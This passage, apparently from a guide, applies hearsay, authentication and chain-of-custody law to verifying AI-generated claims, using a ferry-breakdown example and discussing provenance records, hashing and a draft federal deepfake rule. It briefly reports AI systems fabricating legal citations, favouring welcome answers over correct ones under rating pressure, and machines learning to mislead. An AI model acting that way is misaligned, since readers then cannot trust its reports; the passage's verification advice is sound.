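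Roth replaces the four hearsay dangers with three "black box dangers." *Falsehood by design* covers machines that people built to mislead, such as the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software reported false emissions during pollution tests. It also covers machines that learn to mislead to reach a goal. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress information that would have led other robots to it.

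*Inarticulateness* means that the output is easy to misinterpret even though the machine is well designed and not built to deceive. A worn-out battery can make the eights on a digital thermometer look like sixes. A thermometer in front of an air-conditioning vent gives the right temperature for that spot, but someone may take it for the temperature of the room. A program that reports the "most likely" cause of death can also mislead if nobody knows how likely that cause is. *Analytical error* includes coding mistakes, bad assumptions and bad inputs. If the operator of a breath-alcohol machine tests a suspect too soon after the suspect vomits, the machine may measure alcohol left in the mouth. Police computers have reported resolved warrants as outstanding because nobody had deleted them.

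These dangers do not arise when a machine merely carries a person's words. If someone emails a friend that "John ran the red light," the writer is making the assertion, and the email software is what Roth calls a conduit. But a program that calculates how well two DNA samples match makes a claim of its own. Roth concedes that the line is blurry and gives the example of automatic transcription, which carries a speaker's words but can get them badly wrong when the speaker has a heavy accent.

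Language models can do both in a single sentence. A word-for-word quotation from a retrieved page is much like the email. Any misperception or dishonesty comes from the page's author, and a text comparison will show whether the model copied the words correctly. A summary or calculation is partly the model's own work. Suppose the model finds 14 breakdowns on the island route and 9 on another, and writes that the company had 23. That may be right, but no person ever asserted it. A search for the original maker of the figure will either fail or turn up a website that copied it from an AI answer. The reader has to trace the 14 and the 9 separately and check that the two counts cover the same year and use the same definition of a breakdown.

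### The same dangers in a language model

Retrieval errors are the nearest equivalent of misperception. The search may fetch a page about a different ferry or an out-of-date version of the right page, and the model then writes its answer from that. Even perfect retrieval gives the system only a document about the event, with any errors its author made, whereas an eyewitness saw the event. But retrieval is easier to check than eyesight in one respect, because a reader can open the page that the system fetched if the system kept a record of it.

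Roth wrote that machines do not suffer memory loss, which is true of the thermometers and breath testers she mostly had in mind. A language model answering from its training is closer to a person recalling something, since it can produce the gist of a text while getting the details wrong. But a witness's memory fades, and conversations with other people can alter it, whereas a model's weights stay the same until its developer trains it further. The model's errors therefore depend less on the passage of time than on how often the fact appeared in the training text. Its knowledge also goes out of date, which is a separate problem.

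Paraphrase creates ambiguity. Roth imagines an eyewitness who tells the police that he is "damn sure" of his identification, meaning about 80%, while the jury takes it to mean 99%. In the ferry example, the engineer might write "engine stopped, restarted after two minutes," the news site might count this as a breakdown, and the model's answer might describe it as an engine failure. A lawyer can clear up a witness's wording by asking what he meant. If a reader asks a model what "failure" means in its answer, the model will write a new and probably sensible definition, but the passage in the log is a better guide because that definition may have no connection with how the word got into the answer.

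The closest match for insincerity is pressure to please. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer a welcome answer to a correct one. Prompts can add to the pressure. As the previous section described, models fabricated more legal citations when the prompt signaled that the user expected some. This is the loosest of the four comparisons because a model, unlike a liar, can produce a falsehood without anything like the knowledge that it is untrue. It therefore makes more sense to read the prompt than to speculate about the model's motives. If the consultant asked for evidence that the ferry is unreliable, that is a reason to be suspicious of the answer.

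All of these comparisons have trouble with the top corner of Tribe's triangle, because it is not clear that a language model has beliefs or that its words express them. Roth suggests putting the result of the machine's process in that corner instead. Tribe considered a more radical option in a footnote, where he imagined "an uncompromising behaviorist" who ignores beliefs and asks only how often the event is real when people make such a statement. He doubted that this view was coherent as an account of people. He also thought the behaviorist would still want to know about a speaker's eyesight and tendency to lie, because they affect how often the speaker is right. For an AI system, though, the behaviorist's question is a sensible starting point. Researchers can measure how often a system's claims are true, and how much this changes with retrieval or a leading prompt, without settling whether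 it believes anything.

### Hearsay within hearsay

Many statements contain other statements. Rule 805 allows hearsay within hearsay if each part fits an exception to the rule against hearsay. In the drafters' example, a hospital record gives a patient's age, supplied by his wife. The record fits the exception for routine business records, but that exception covers only people doing their jobs, and the wife was not working for the hospital. Her statement needs its own exception, and may qualify as a statement made to help doctors treat the patient.

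In the ferry example, the engineer's log probably qualifies as a business record. The news site's summary and the consultant's report are both statements by people, and neither fits an obvious exception, so a court would probably keep the figure out. But Rule 805 would not apply to the AI summary, because a machine's output is not a statement. Anyone borrowing the hearsay rule for AI-generated claims should therefore extend it to cover the AI summary too.

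Checking every link matters because small errors add up. If each of the four links (the log, the news summary, the AI summary and the report) is accurate 95% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects an earlier mistake, the claim has a 0.95⁴, or about 81%, chance of coming through intact. The chance of an error therefore rises from one in 20 for a single link to almost one in five for all four.

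The independence assumption matters less than it may seem. If the errors always happened together, the whole chain would be right 95% of the time. If they never overlapped, each link would spoil a different 5% of claims and the chain would be right 80% of the time. The true figure must lie between these two, and assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range. A single weak link matters more. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in about 17% of the answers from two legal research tools. If the AI summary introduced errors at that rate, the whole chain would be right 71% of the time.

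A person who reads the log directly removes three of the four links. Finding more websites with the same figure does not shorten the chain. If ten sites copied the number from one news summary, their agreement shows only that they copied it correctly. The engineer could still have miscounted, or the first journalist could have misread the log.

Judges sometimes warn juries about the extra steps in hearsay. Queensland Courts' *Caution in Using Hearsay*, a model instruction from Australia, reminds jurors that the original statement reaches them through the perceptions, interpretations and recollections of the witness, who may have misheard it. AI summaries seldom come with such a warning, so a reader who sees one fluent sentence and one link may not know that there were four steps.

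### When the maker had a reason to be accurate

The hearsay rule has nearly 30 exceptions, and many of them cover situations in which people supposedly have good reason to get things right. Two of these are useful for judging any source.

The business records exception, Rule 803(6), covers a record made at or near the time of an event by someone with knowledge of it, or from information that person supplied. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and must have made such records as a regular practice. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that the source of the information or the way the business prepared the record makes it untrustworthy. The drafters trusted these records because regular work builds habits of precision, employees have a duty to be accurate, and the business itself relies on the records. For example, the ferry company may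 order the wrong parts if the ferry's log is wrong.

The reasoning fails if the business made the record for some other purpose. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered as evidence a statement its late engineer had given to company and state officials two days after an accident at a crossing. The Supreme Court held that the statement was not a business record, even though the railroad regularly took such statements, because they were mainly useful for fighting lawsuits rather than for running trains. By the same test, the ferry company's repair log deserves more trust than a letter from its lawyers about the number of breakdowns.

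AI-written records can look like business records without having the qualities that make business records reliable. Suppose a clinic's software automatically writes and files a summary of every appointment. The summaries are prompt and regular, but if the doctor never reads them, nobody with knowledge of the appointment has confirmed them. If the clinic never uses them either, their mistakes may go unnoticed.

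Rule 803(4) makes an exception for statements that people make to get medical diagnosis or treatment. The statements must be reasonably relevant to that purpose and describe the patient's medical history, symptoms, or the start or general cause of the symptoms. Patients have a reason to tell the truth, because lying about where it hurts may get them the wrong treatment. A patient's statement that a car hit him qualifies, but his statement that the car ran a red light does not, because the color of the light doesn't affect his treatment.

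Dividing a statement this way is useful beyond medicine. Suppose a programmer reports a fault to the people who maintain some software. She has good reason to copy the error message correctly, because she wants them to fix the fault. She has less reason to be careful when she adds that the company has ignored the problem for years. An AI system might cite her report for either point, and the citation would look the same.

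The people these exceptions cover have a reason to be accurate, but they can still be wrong or dishonest. Sevier (2023), in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*, notes research in which people admitted lying to their doctors. He is equally doubtful about the exception for excited utterances. It assumes that a startled person has no time to invent a story, but he points out that stress can distort what people notice. A good motive reduces the danger of insincerity but may not reduce the other three dangers.

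### Excluding hearsay or discounting it

The main alternative to excluding hearsay is to admit it but give it less weight. The choice depends partly on whether people discount secondhand statements on their own.

In experiments, mock jurors mostly do discount hearsay for its weaknesses. Sevier's 2015 study gave them a hypothetical criminal case with flawed testimony. They discounted the testimony equally whether the flaw lay with the witness in court or with the absent declarant, whom nobody had cross-examined. In a second experiment, they discounted it more as he added layers of hearsay. His 2023 article reports three replications that support the earlier findings, and reviews studies by others in which mock jurors took account of a declarant's age and suggestibility. Sevier's *Omission Suspicion* tested whether jurors care why a lawyer has used hearsay instead of a live witness. They discounted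 the hearsay much more when the lawyer seemed to be shielding the declarant from questions.

These results are evidence against the idea that jurors accept hearsay uncritically. They do not show that jurors discount it by the right amount, which is harder to test because somebody has to decide what the right amount is. Cross-examination is also meant to reveal flaws that jurors would otherwise not know about, and the experiments don't capture this problem well. Mock jurors can respond to a declarant's poor view of the scene only if the case materials reveal it. In a real trial, an absent declarant's poor eyesight may never come up, so jurors can't adjust for it. Unlike Sevier's participants, the reader of an AI summary often doesn't know how many layers of hearsay are involved, and so can't adjust for them either.

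Outside the courtroom, people may believe secondhand reports more readily than firsthand ones. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) describes a study of two million employee reports of workplace misconduct from 2004 to 2017. Managers were nearly twice as likely to substantiate secondhand reports as firsthand ones, although they claimed to trust firsthand accounts more. They assumed that someone reporting on another person's behalf wanted to help and had already checked the story. They may have been right, because people may pass on only the complaints that seem solid. But it is risky to assume the same of an AI system, which can look like a neutral party that has checked a claim when it has not.

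Even if jurors overvalue hearsay, excluding it can make their judgment less accurate. Suppose that a statement deserves a weight of 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that jurors would give it 50, an error of 20 points. Excluding the statement gives it a weight of zero, an error of 30. Exclusion reduces the error only if jurors would have given the statement more than 60, twice what it deserves. This comparison treats overvaluing and undervaluing evidence as equally bad, which is wrong in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is usually considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. It still shows that ignoring evidence is a drastic way to correct for its weaknesses.

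Excluding hearsay can do the most harm when the people who knew the facts are dead. Legal History Blog's *Sklansky on Slavery and the Hearsay Rule* (2022) describes David Sklansky's research on *Queen v. Hepburn*, an 1813 Supreme Court decision. The Court refused to allow hearsay evidence that a mother and daughter had a free ancestor, so they remained in slavery. Sklansky argues that this case, more than any other, turned a flexible preference for live testimony into a rigid ban on hearsay.

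Modern critics add that the ban is hard to apply. Bernstein and Simon-Kerr (2026) write in *Keeping Evidence Real* that the hearsay rules defy "consistent application." The drafters of the federal rules knew most of these objections and considered letting judges weigh each piece of hearsay individually, but they thought this would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict, so that lawyers would struggle to prepare for trial. Canadian courts have gone further toward flexibility. According to *Hearsay in Civil Courts*, they came to see the old exceptions as too rigid and now look to the principles behind them, necessity and reliability.

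The drafters' worry about predictability hardly applies to someone checking an AI answer, who has no opposing lawyer to surprise, but a better argument for exclusion does. The *Preliminary Note* observes that when the declarant is available, the real question is who has to produce him. Exclusion puts that work on the person who wants to use the statement. An editor does the same by refusing to print any AI-generated figure until the writer has opened the original. This policy is reasonable when the original is easy to get. When the original is lost or the only person who knew has died, it makes more sense to use the claim but give it less weight.

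### Weighing one claim under the English Act

England made this choice for civil cases in the Civil Evidence Act 1995. Section 1 stops courts from excluding evidence because it is hearsay. Section 4 requires them to consider anything that bears on the evidence's reliability, and lists six factors. All six apply to the consultant's claim that the ferry broke down 14 times.

| Factor in section 4 | The ferry claim |
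|---|---|
| Could the party reasonably have produced the original maker? | Yes. The engineer still works for the company, and the consultant never called him. |
| Did the maker record the matter when it happened? | Probably. The log has a dated entry for each repair. |
| Is it multiple hearsay? | Yes. A journalist, an AI system and the consultant all stand between the log and the council. |
| Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent? | Perhaps. The engineer wants a new engine, and the consultant asked the AI system for evidence of unreliability. |
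| Is it an edited account, or one made with others or for a particular purpose? | Yes. The journalist shortened the log, and the AI system shortened the article. |
| Do the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation? | Probably not, but the consultant cited the news site and left out the AI summary. |

The Act gives no formula for combining these answers, and judges could reasonably differ on how much weight to give the claim. Counting the answers for and against would be a mistake, since some matter much more than others. Here the log looks fairly good, and most of the doubt comes from what happened to the figure afterward. The council could remove nearly all of that doubt by asking the company for the log. It would then have to decide whether a two-minute stop counts as a breakdown, and whether an engineer who wants a new engine has overcounted.

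## Show that the source is genuine

Suppose the town council asks the ferry company for the engineer's repair log, and a PDF arrives by email. Before counting the breakdowns in it, someone should check that it is the log. An employee may have sent an old copy or the wrong boat's records or, less likely, someone may have made the whole thing up. Lawyers call this step authentication, and it does not show that the log's contents are true.

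### The low bar in Rule 901

Under Rule 901(a), the proponent needs only evidence that could persuade a reasonable jury, which is the lower of the two standards of proof. How much evidence that takes depends on what the proponent says the item is. The email is enough to show that the PDF is "the file the company sent us," but not that it is the log the engineer kept on board, because the email doesn't show what happened to the file between the engine room and the office.

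Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of how to authenticate evidence. The most familiar is testimony from a witness with knowledge, such as the engineer, who can look at the PDF and recognize his own entries. A proponent can also point to distinctive characteristics, such as the engineer's odd abbreviations in the log, or a mention of a fuel pump that the company's invoices show arriving that week. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent can describe a process or system and show that it produces an accurate result, which would suit a log that the engine's software wrote automatically.

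Distinctive characteristics are poor evidence that an AI citation is genuine. They help authenticate the log because a forger probably wouldn't know about the abbreviations or the pump. But a language model can generate a docket number and the names of three judges as easily as any other words, whether or not the case exists. The reader needs something closer to a witness with knowledge, meaning a person who has opened the source.

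Rule 902 lists items that are self-authenticating, meaning that no witness has to show they are genuine. They include sealed and signed public documents, certified copies of public records, official publications, newspapers and notarized documents. The drafters thought that forgeries of most of these were unlikely, and the opponent can still argue that a particular one is fake. Business records qualify if someone responsible for them signs a certificate. Since 2017, a certificate has also been enough for output from an electronic system and for data copied from a device. An expert can verify the copied data by comparing hashes (short values computed from the files).

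People can disagree about which sources belong on the list. In May 2026 the federal drafting committee voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on adding the records of federally recognized Indian tribes. According to Furman, the federal defenders objected that record-keeping may vary between tribes and that outsiders generally can't inspect the records. The majority saw no reason to treat tribes differently from the other governments on the list.

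A reader can use the same shortcut and accept a judgment from a court's own website without further checks. This trust depends on where the document came from, so it does not extend to a chatbot's description of a judgment.

### How courts use the process route

Parties seldom rely on Rule 901(b)(9), though it sounds made for AI. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under this rule. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in two. The opponent raised it in eight, often to argue that the proponent should have used it, and the court itself named it as a suitable method in ten, with some overlap. Thirteen of the opinions also mentioned a witness with knowledge, five certificates under Rule 902, and four distinctive characteristics.

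Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal the rule. He argues that the other examples in Rule 901(b) authenticate a particular item, while this one describes a machine that produces items. The drafting committee agrees that it is an odd fit but worries about losing a way to authenticate readings from simple devices such as electric scales. The essay suggests repeal would disrupt little, since a witness could usually fill the gap. None of its 19 cases involved a scale, and most were about phones, computers and similar systems. This isn't strong evidence that nobody needs the rule for scales, because a judge has no reason to write an opinion about a reading that neither side disputes.

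Courts applying the rule mix up authenticity and reliability, which is the essay's more useful finding for anyone checking AI citations. A federal court in Louisiana had to decide whether Google Earth screenshots of a roof were authentic. It relied on Judge Kozinski's opinion about the digital tack, in which he wrote that a proponent would have to establish the program's "reliability and accuracy." That is much harder than showing that the screenshots came from Google Earth. A court in Mississippi held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. Both courts were following the wording of Rule 901(b)(9), which calls for an accurate result.

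An AI tool's good accuracy score doesn't prove that a particular citation is real. Even if 95% of the tool's citations are genuine, that citation could be among the other 5%.

### Four checks on one summary

Suppose a councillor asks an AI system about the ferry and gets a three-sentence summary with a citation for each sentence. According to the summary, the company's 2025 annual report describes the boat as "fit for service," the repair log shows 14 breakdowns, and the average delay across the year's 2,190 sailings was 11 minutes. She can check the citations in four steps, starting with the easiest.

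She first checks that each source exists, using something other than the chatbot. The best place to look is wherever the publisher would keep it, such as the company's reports page or, for a judgment, the court's records. Many journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that anyone can look up. A failed search means more when the collection is more complete. If the company lists every annual report since 1998 except the one for 2025, that is strong evidence that the report doesn't exist, at least not yet. Failing to find an old staff newsletter on the web means very little.

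Next, she checks that she has found the item named in the citation. The link labeled "repair log" might open the log of the company's other boat, which had nine breakdowns. The figure of 14 could still be right, but that log would not be evidence for it. Comparing several details catches most such mismatches, because a bad citation can combine a real title with the wrong author, or a real DOI with another article's title.

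Then she checks the version, because the company might have posted its annual report in February and a corrected one in April. Laws change too. Before December 2023, Rule 106, which lets a party add missing context to the other side's evidence, covered only written or recorded statements. It now covers spoken ones as well, so an AI system that relied on an older copy could quote the old rule accurately but misstate the current law.

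Finally, she searches the April report for the quoted words. A text search can miss a real quotation if a line break splits a word or if the scanning software misread a letter. Searching for a few distinctive words from the middle of the quotation avoids most of these problems. If that fails too, she should look at the page itself before deciding that the quotation is false.

### Originals, context and summaries

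These checks work only on the source itself, and the rules of evidence have a similar requirement. Under Rule 1002, a party who wants to prove what a writing, recording or photograph contains must normally produce the original. Exact wording often matters, and people make mistakes when they copy a document or describe it from memory. Under Rule 1003, a photocopy is usually good enough, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using a copy would be unfair. Rule 1004 excuses a party whose original is lost or destroyed, unless that party lost or destroyed it in bad faith. An AI paraphrase does not count as a copy because it does not reproduce the original.

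The rule applies only to proof of a document's contents. The engineer could testify that the engine stopped on May 3 without producing the log, because he would be describing the engine. The AI system did not observe the engine, and its second sentence describes the log's contents, so the councillor has to find the right log and read it.

Rule 106 deals with quotations that are accurate but selective. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that any other part fairness requires be introduced at the same time. Suppose the full sentence in the annual report is, "The boat is fit for service until spring, when the engine will need replacing." The words in the summary would pass the quotation check, but they leave out the part that matters most to the council. The councillor has no opposing side to insist on the rest, so she has to read the text around each quotation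 herself.

Rule 1006 allows a party to prove the contents of records with a summary, chart or calculation if there are too many records to examine conveniently in court. The party must let the other side examine or copy the originals or duplicates. Of the three sentences in the AI summary, only the one about delays could qualify, since the annual report and the log are short enough to read. That sentence would fail the access requirement if its citation gave only "company sailing records," but would meet it if the citation linked to a spreadsheet of all 2,190 sailings. The councillor could then recalculate the average, or at least compare 30 or so entries with the timetable.

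### Draft Rule 901(c): grounds first, then proof

Checking whether a document or recording is a skillful forgery can take far longer than looking up a citation, so courts need a way to decide when the effort is worthwhile. The drafting committee has worked on this problem for deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or other items faked with AI. Furman's report sets out the committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c), which has two steps.

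The opponent must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Calling the item a deepfake is not enough. If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the item will usually not be enough at this stage, because a good fake could fool the witness too. The draft also covers self-authenticating items, and the committee considers newspapers and other publications the most obvious ones at risk.

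Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a September memo in which Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, proposed eight kinds of evidence that would count as grounds for a challenge. They include missing metadata (the information a file carries about its own history), inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself. Another of the eight is the proponent's known use of generative AI tools, and anyone checking an AI-generated answer already has that evidence.

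The committee requires grounds so that a bare claim of "deepfake" does not make the court and the proponent spend time and money disproving it. The draft does not directly address the "liar's dividend," the advantage dishonest people gain when deepfakes make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Courts have handled unsupported suggestions of fakery inconsistently. Audrey Mitchell, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a trial in which the judge let defense lawyers ask an agent whether AI had manipulated a video, though they could offer no support for the theory. But in *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld a judge's refusal to let the defense demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defense had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. The committee would rely on existing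 powers like this one to stop lawyers from telling juries that they can't believe anything they see.

*Deepfakes in Court* proposes a method that judges could use immediately, without a new rule, to manage disputed items. Before letting the jury decide whether an item is authentic, the judge would consider under Rule 403 whether the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the item's value as evidence. But Rule 403 favors admission, and a convincing fake looks like valuable evidence, so the draft's second step would probably keep more fakes out.

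### Why the committee is waiting

By May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had worked on the draft over six meetings and had "prepared, but not approved" it. Furman said the main reason for waiting is that few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial-level judges, including bankruptcy and magistrate judges. Brinsa reports that 931 replied (45%), and that 15 of them (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen it happen once. The committee wants to keep a finished draft in reserve in case the problem grows, because technology changes quickly and rulemaking is slow.

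The survey counts challenges, so it misses any fake that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later dropped the case without explanation on the docket, and the committee learned of the fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. Still, the case shows that a fake can do serious damage without a court ever ruling on its authenticity. Delfino (2025), a law professor who sent the committee her own version of Rule 901(c), argues that existing methods, such as witness testimony and metadata checks, may not be enough to detect AI manipulation.

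The committee took up deepfakes again in Boston on October 15, 2026, where it first heard from a panel of experts. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images, and that companies' watermarks would improve but never become completely reliable. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't tell recent models' output from authentic material. If they are right, courts will have to depend more on a file's history than on its appearance. The draft had not been approved before the meeting, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

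Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the council of senior judges updated its guidelines in October to help federally appointed judges with AI tools and deepfakes. A council can revise guidelines much faster than the United States can amend a federal rule, but guidelines do not change what a party has to prove. In criminal and other federal matters, section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act sets that standard for electronic documents, and it is about as low as the standard in Rule 901(a). The proponent needs evidence "capable of supporting a finding" that the document is what it purports to be. This low standard limits the liar's dividend at the admissibility stage, because an opponent can't keep a document out merely by calling it fake. It does less to stop the opponent from raising doubts about the document afterward.

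### Should the bar be low for AI citations?

A low standard makes sense in court because most documents that parties offer are genuine, checking all of them would be expensive, and the other side will usually challenge a suspicious one. AI citations, however, are often fabricated, take only a few minutes to look up, and usually have no opponent to challenge them.

Suppose that looking up a citation takes three minutes and always reveals whether the source exists. The lookup is worth doing if the chance that the citation is fake, multiplied by the time lost by relying on a fake, exceeds three minutes. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, 6.57% of GPT-5.1's case citations were nonexistent or mismatched. At that rate, the lookup is worth doing if relying on a bad citation would waste more than about 46 minutes. At the 1.23% rate of the best version of GPT-4o, the threshold is about four hours.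 The lawyers in *Mata* lost far more than that, but someone settling a bet over dinner would lose less and can reasonably skip the lookup.

For any work that other people will rely on, the standard for showing that a source exists should be higher than Rule 901's. A reader should look up every citation, even without specific grounds for suspicion, because the known rate of fabrication is reason enough. The reader should also check quotations, which takes little extra time once the source is open. Routine lookups also reduce the liar's dividend, because a company will have trouble dismissing an embarrassing report as an AI invention if anyone can find the report in a minute.

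One objection is that a strict rule would penalize genuine sources that are hard to find, such as a parish register or a court decision available only in a paid database. This is a good reason to distinguish a source that the reader could not check from one that a complete index shows does not exist, but not to assume that the unchecked source is real.

The two-step approach of the draft deepfake rule works better for the rarer and more expensive question of whether a document that does exist is a forgery. The council has no reason to hire a forensic examiner for every PDF it receives. But suppose the metadata shows that the repair log file was created the day after the council asked for it, although its entries run from January to December. An employee could simply have scanned a paper log that day, but the date is still reason enough to ask the company for the paper original.

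## Keep the record from source to sentence

Suppose the ferry company finds the paper log, and its entries match the PDF. The council now has a genuine log, but it doesn't know how the figure of 14 got from the log into the consultant's report, or whether anyone changed it on the way. Forensic examiners have the same problem with blood samples and hard drives, and they solve it with a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. The equivalent for a claim is a provenance record, a stored account of where the claim came from and what happened to it.

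### Custody of a sample and a file

Suppose an investigator suspects that dirty fuel caused the breakdowns. She photographs the ferry's tank and draws some fuel into a clean bottle. She writes a unique number, the date, time and place, and her initials on the label. She seals the bottle with tape that tears visibly if anyone opens it, and signs across the tape. Whenever the bottle changes hands, both people sign a form. Between transfers it sits in a locked store with a visitor log. The laboratory's analyst checks the seal and number against the form before opening the bottle, records how much fuel she uses, and reseals the rest so that another laboratory can repeat the test.

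The investigator also wants the data on the engine's computer, but she can't seal a file with tape. She connects the drive through a write blocker, a device that lets her read it but not change it, and makes a complete copy. She then computes hashes of the original and the copy. If they match, the copy is exact. She locks the original away and works on the copy, and months later another examiner can compute the hash again to confirm that nobody has altered it.

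The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin with 2cf24dba, and with a capital H they begin with 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the chance that two different files produce the same one by accident is negligible. Researchers have built pairs of different files that produce the same value under older methods such as MD5, which is a good reason to avoid those methods.

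Under ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard for digital evidence, the custody record should identify the item, list who had access to it and when, and explain why anyone took it out of storage. If an examiner can't avoid changing the data, the record should include the change, the reason for it, and the name of the person responsible. Recording changes this way is especially useful for AI-generated text because people routinely edit it.

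Rule 902(14) lets a party authenticate copied data with a certificate instead of a witness. A qualified person certifies that she checked the copy by "a process of digital identification," usually by comparing hashes. The party offering the data must give the other side written notice before the trial and a fair chance to inspect the data and the certificate. The other side can still object on other grounds, such as hearsay. The certificate shows only that the copy matches what was on the drive when the examiner copied it, not that the engineer's entries are true.

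### When a gap keeps evidence out

Courts accept imperfect chains of custody. In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), one person who had handled marijuana seized at sea did not testify. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit still upheld its use at trial, because a precise chain was not an "iron-clad requirement." The prosecution needed enough proof that this was the same marijuana and that nobody had materially altered it. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that gaps in the chain normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility.

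This follows from the low standard for authentication. If one signature is missing from the form but the seal on the fuel bottle is intact, a reasonable jury could still conclude that this is the right bottle, and the opponent can point out the missing signature. American courts treat some machine evidence the same way. According to *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), when the police don't follow the protocol for a breath-alcohol test, this affects the weight of the result but does not keep it out.

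A gap is more serious when someone could have swapped the item without anyone noticing. In *Graham v. State* (1970), Indiana's Supreme Court reversed a heroin conviction because of an unexplained gap in the custody of the powder. It warned that the danger of tampering or mistake is greatest for small items that resemble familiar substances. A gap matters less for a gun, because an officer can recognize it by its serial number even if nobody signed for it. Evidence of actual tampering, such as a torn seal or a change in weight, also makes exclusion more likely.

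Text on a web page is more like the powder than the gun, because someone can change it without leaving a visible trace. If the owner of a news site changes a figure from 14 to 11, later readers can't tell. A gap in the record of a web source therefore deserves more suspicion than courts usually give a missing signature.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how often custody fails. Gaps come to light mainly when somebody examines the record, and even a complete record can be false. In 2011 Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a Massachusetts drug laboratory, took 90 samples from the evidence store without signing them out, and forged a colleague's initials in the logbook to cover it up. Someone counting missing signatures would have accepted the forged ones as valid. She also reported results for samples she had never tested. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases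 in which she had been involved.

### A record for one sentence

*TimeMark* (Che, Du and Gao, 2026), a proposal for dating AI-generated text, derives five requirements from American and European rules on electronic evidence. The evidence should be authentic, come from a reliable process, reveal later changes, allow outsiders to check it, and arise from routine work. The last requirement would count against a consultant who reconstructed the record of his searches after the council complained. In *Palmer v. Hoffman*, a similar requirement counted against a railroad whose engineer gave his statement after the accident.

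For the consultant's claim about the ferry, a record could look like either of these:

| Step | Complete record | Broken record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The island ferry broke down 14 times in 2025. | The same |
| Query | "Find evidence that the island ferry is unreliable," February 9, 2026, 10:41 | The same |
| Page retrieved | News article on ferry repairs, 10:42, with its address and a saved copy | The address and time, but no saved copy |
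| Hash of the page | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Passage used | "The company's repair log lists 14 breakdowns" | Blank |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings | "AI assistant" |
| Edits | The model wrote "suffered 14 breakdowns." The consultant changed this to "broke down 14 times" on February 10. | Blank |
| Reviewer | A named colleague compared the sentence with the saved article on February 11. She did not see the repair log. | "Checked" |

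Suppose the news site changes its figure to 11 in May, and a council staff member then checks the claim. With the complete record, she computes the hash of the saved copy and gets 7c1e…, so the copy has not changed since the consultant recorded that value. She sees that the passage supports the sentence and that the consultant's edit did not change the meaning. When she finds 11 on the live page, she can conclude that the sentence reported the article fairly in February but may now be wrong. She also knows that the reviewer never saw the log, so she still has to check it herself.

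With the broken record, she can tell only that the live page differs from the one the AI system fetched. She can't recover the February text from the hash. The article may have said 14 and later changed, or it may have said 11 all along, in which case the model or the consultant got the number wrong and the hash differs only because the site has added an advertisement. If a web archive has a February copy with the same hash, that copy is the page the system fetched. A mismatch would prove little, because archives often alter pages slightly when they save them.

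Small changes like this are common. An early copy of Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) mentions a bacterium in a Yellowstone "hotspring." A later copy, with the shorter browser title *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), has "hot spring." The hidden description for search engines also differs. The later copy's metadata shows a change on October 7, but both copies display the date September 23. Adding one space to a page changes its hash as thoroughly as rewriting its main finding would. Saving the passage separately with its own hash is therefore useful, because that hash will still match if only the rest of the page changes.

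Even the complete record does not show that the ferry broke down 14 times. If the journalist miscounted, the saved copy contains the same mistake. The hash can also show only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, so a dishonest consultant could edit the article before saving and hashing it. He could make the forgery harder to suspect by sending the hash to an independent time-stamping service, which signs it together with the time. The signature proves that the file existed by then, without revealing its contents to the service. It would rule out a forgery made in May, but not one made in February.

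### What survives when someone copies the text

A councillor who receives only the consultant's sentence, pasted into an email, has none of this information. Some tools attach provenance to the text, while others keep it in a log that the reader may not be able to see.

The best-known standard for attaching such a record to a file comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Its signed manifest records where a file came from, each edit, and who signed for each step. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes how software checks that the hash in the manifest matches the file and that the signer's certificate traces back to a trusted authority. For the consultant's PDF, these checks could show that his firm signed the report and that nobody has changed it since. They would not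 show where each sentence came from unless the firm had recorded that too.

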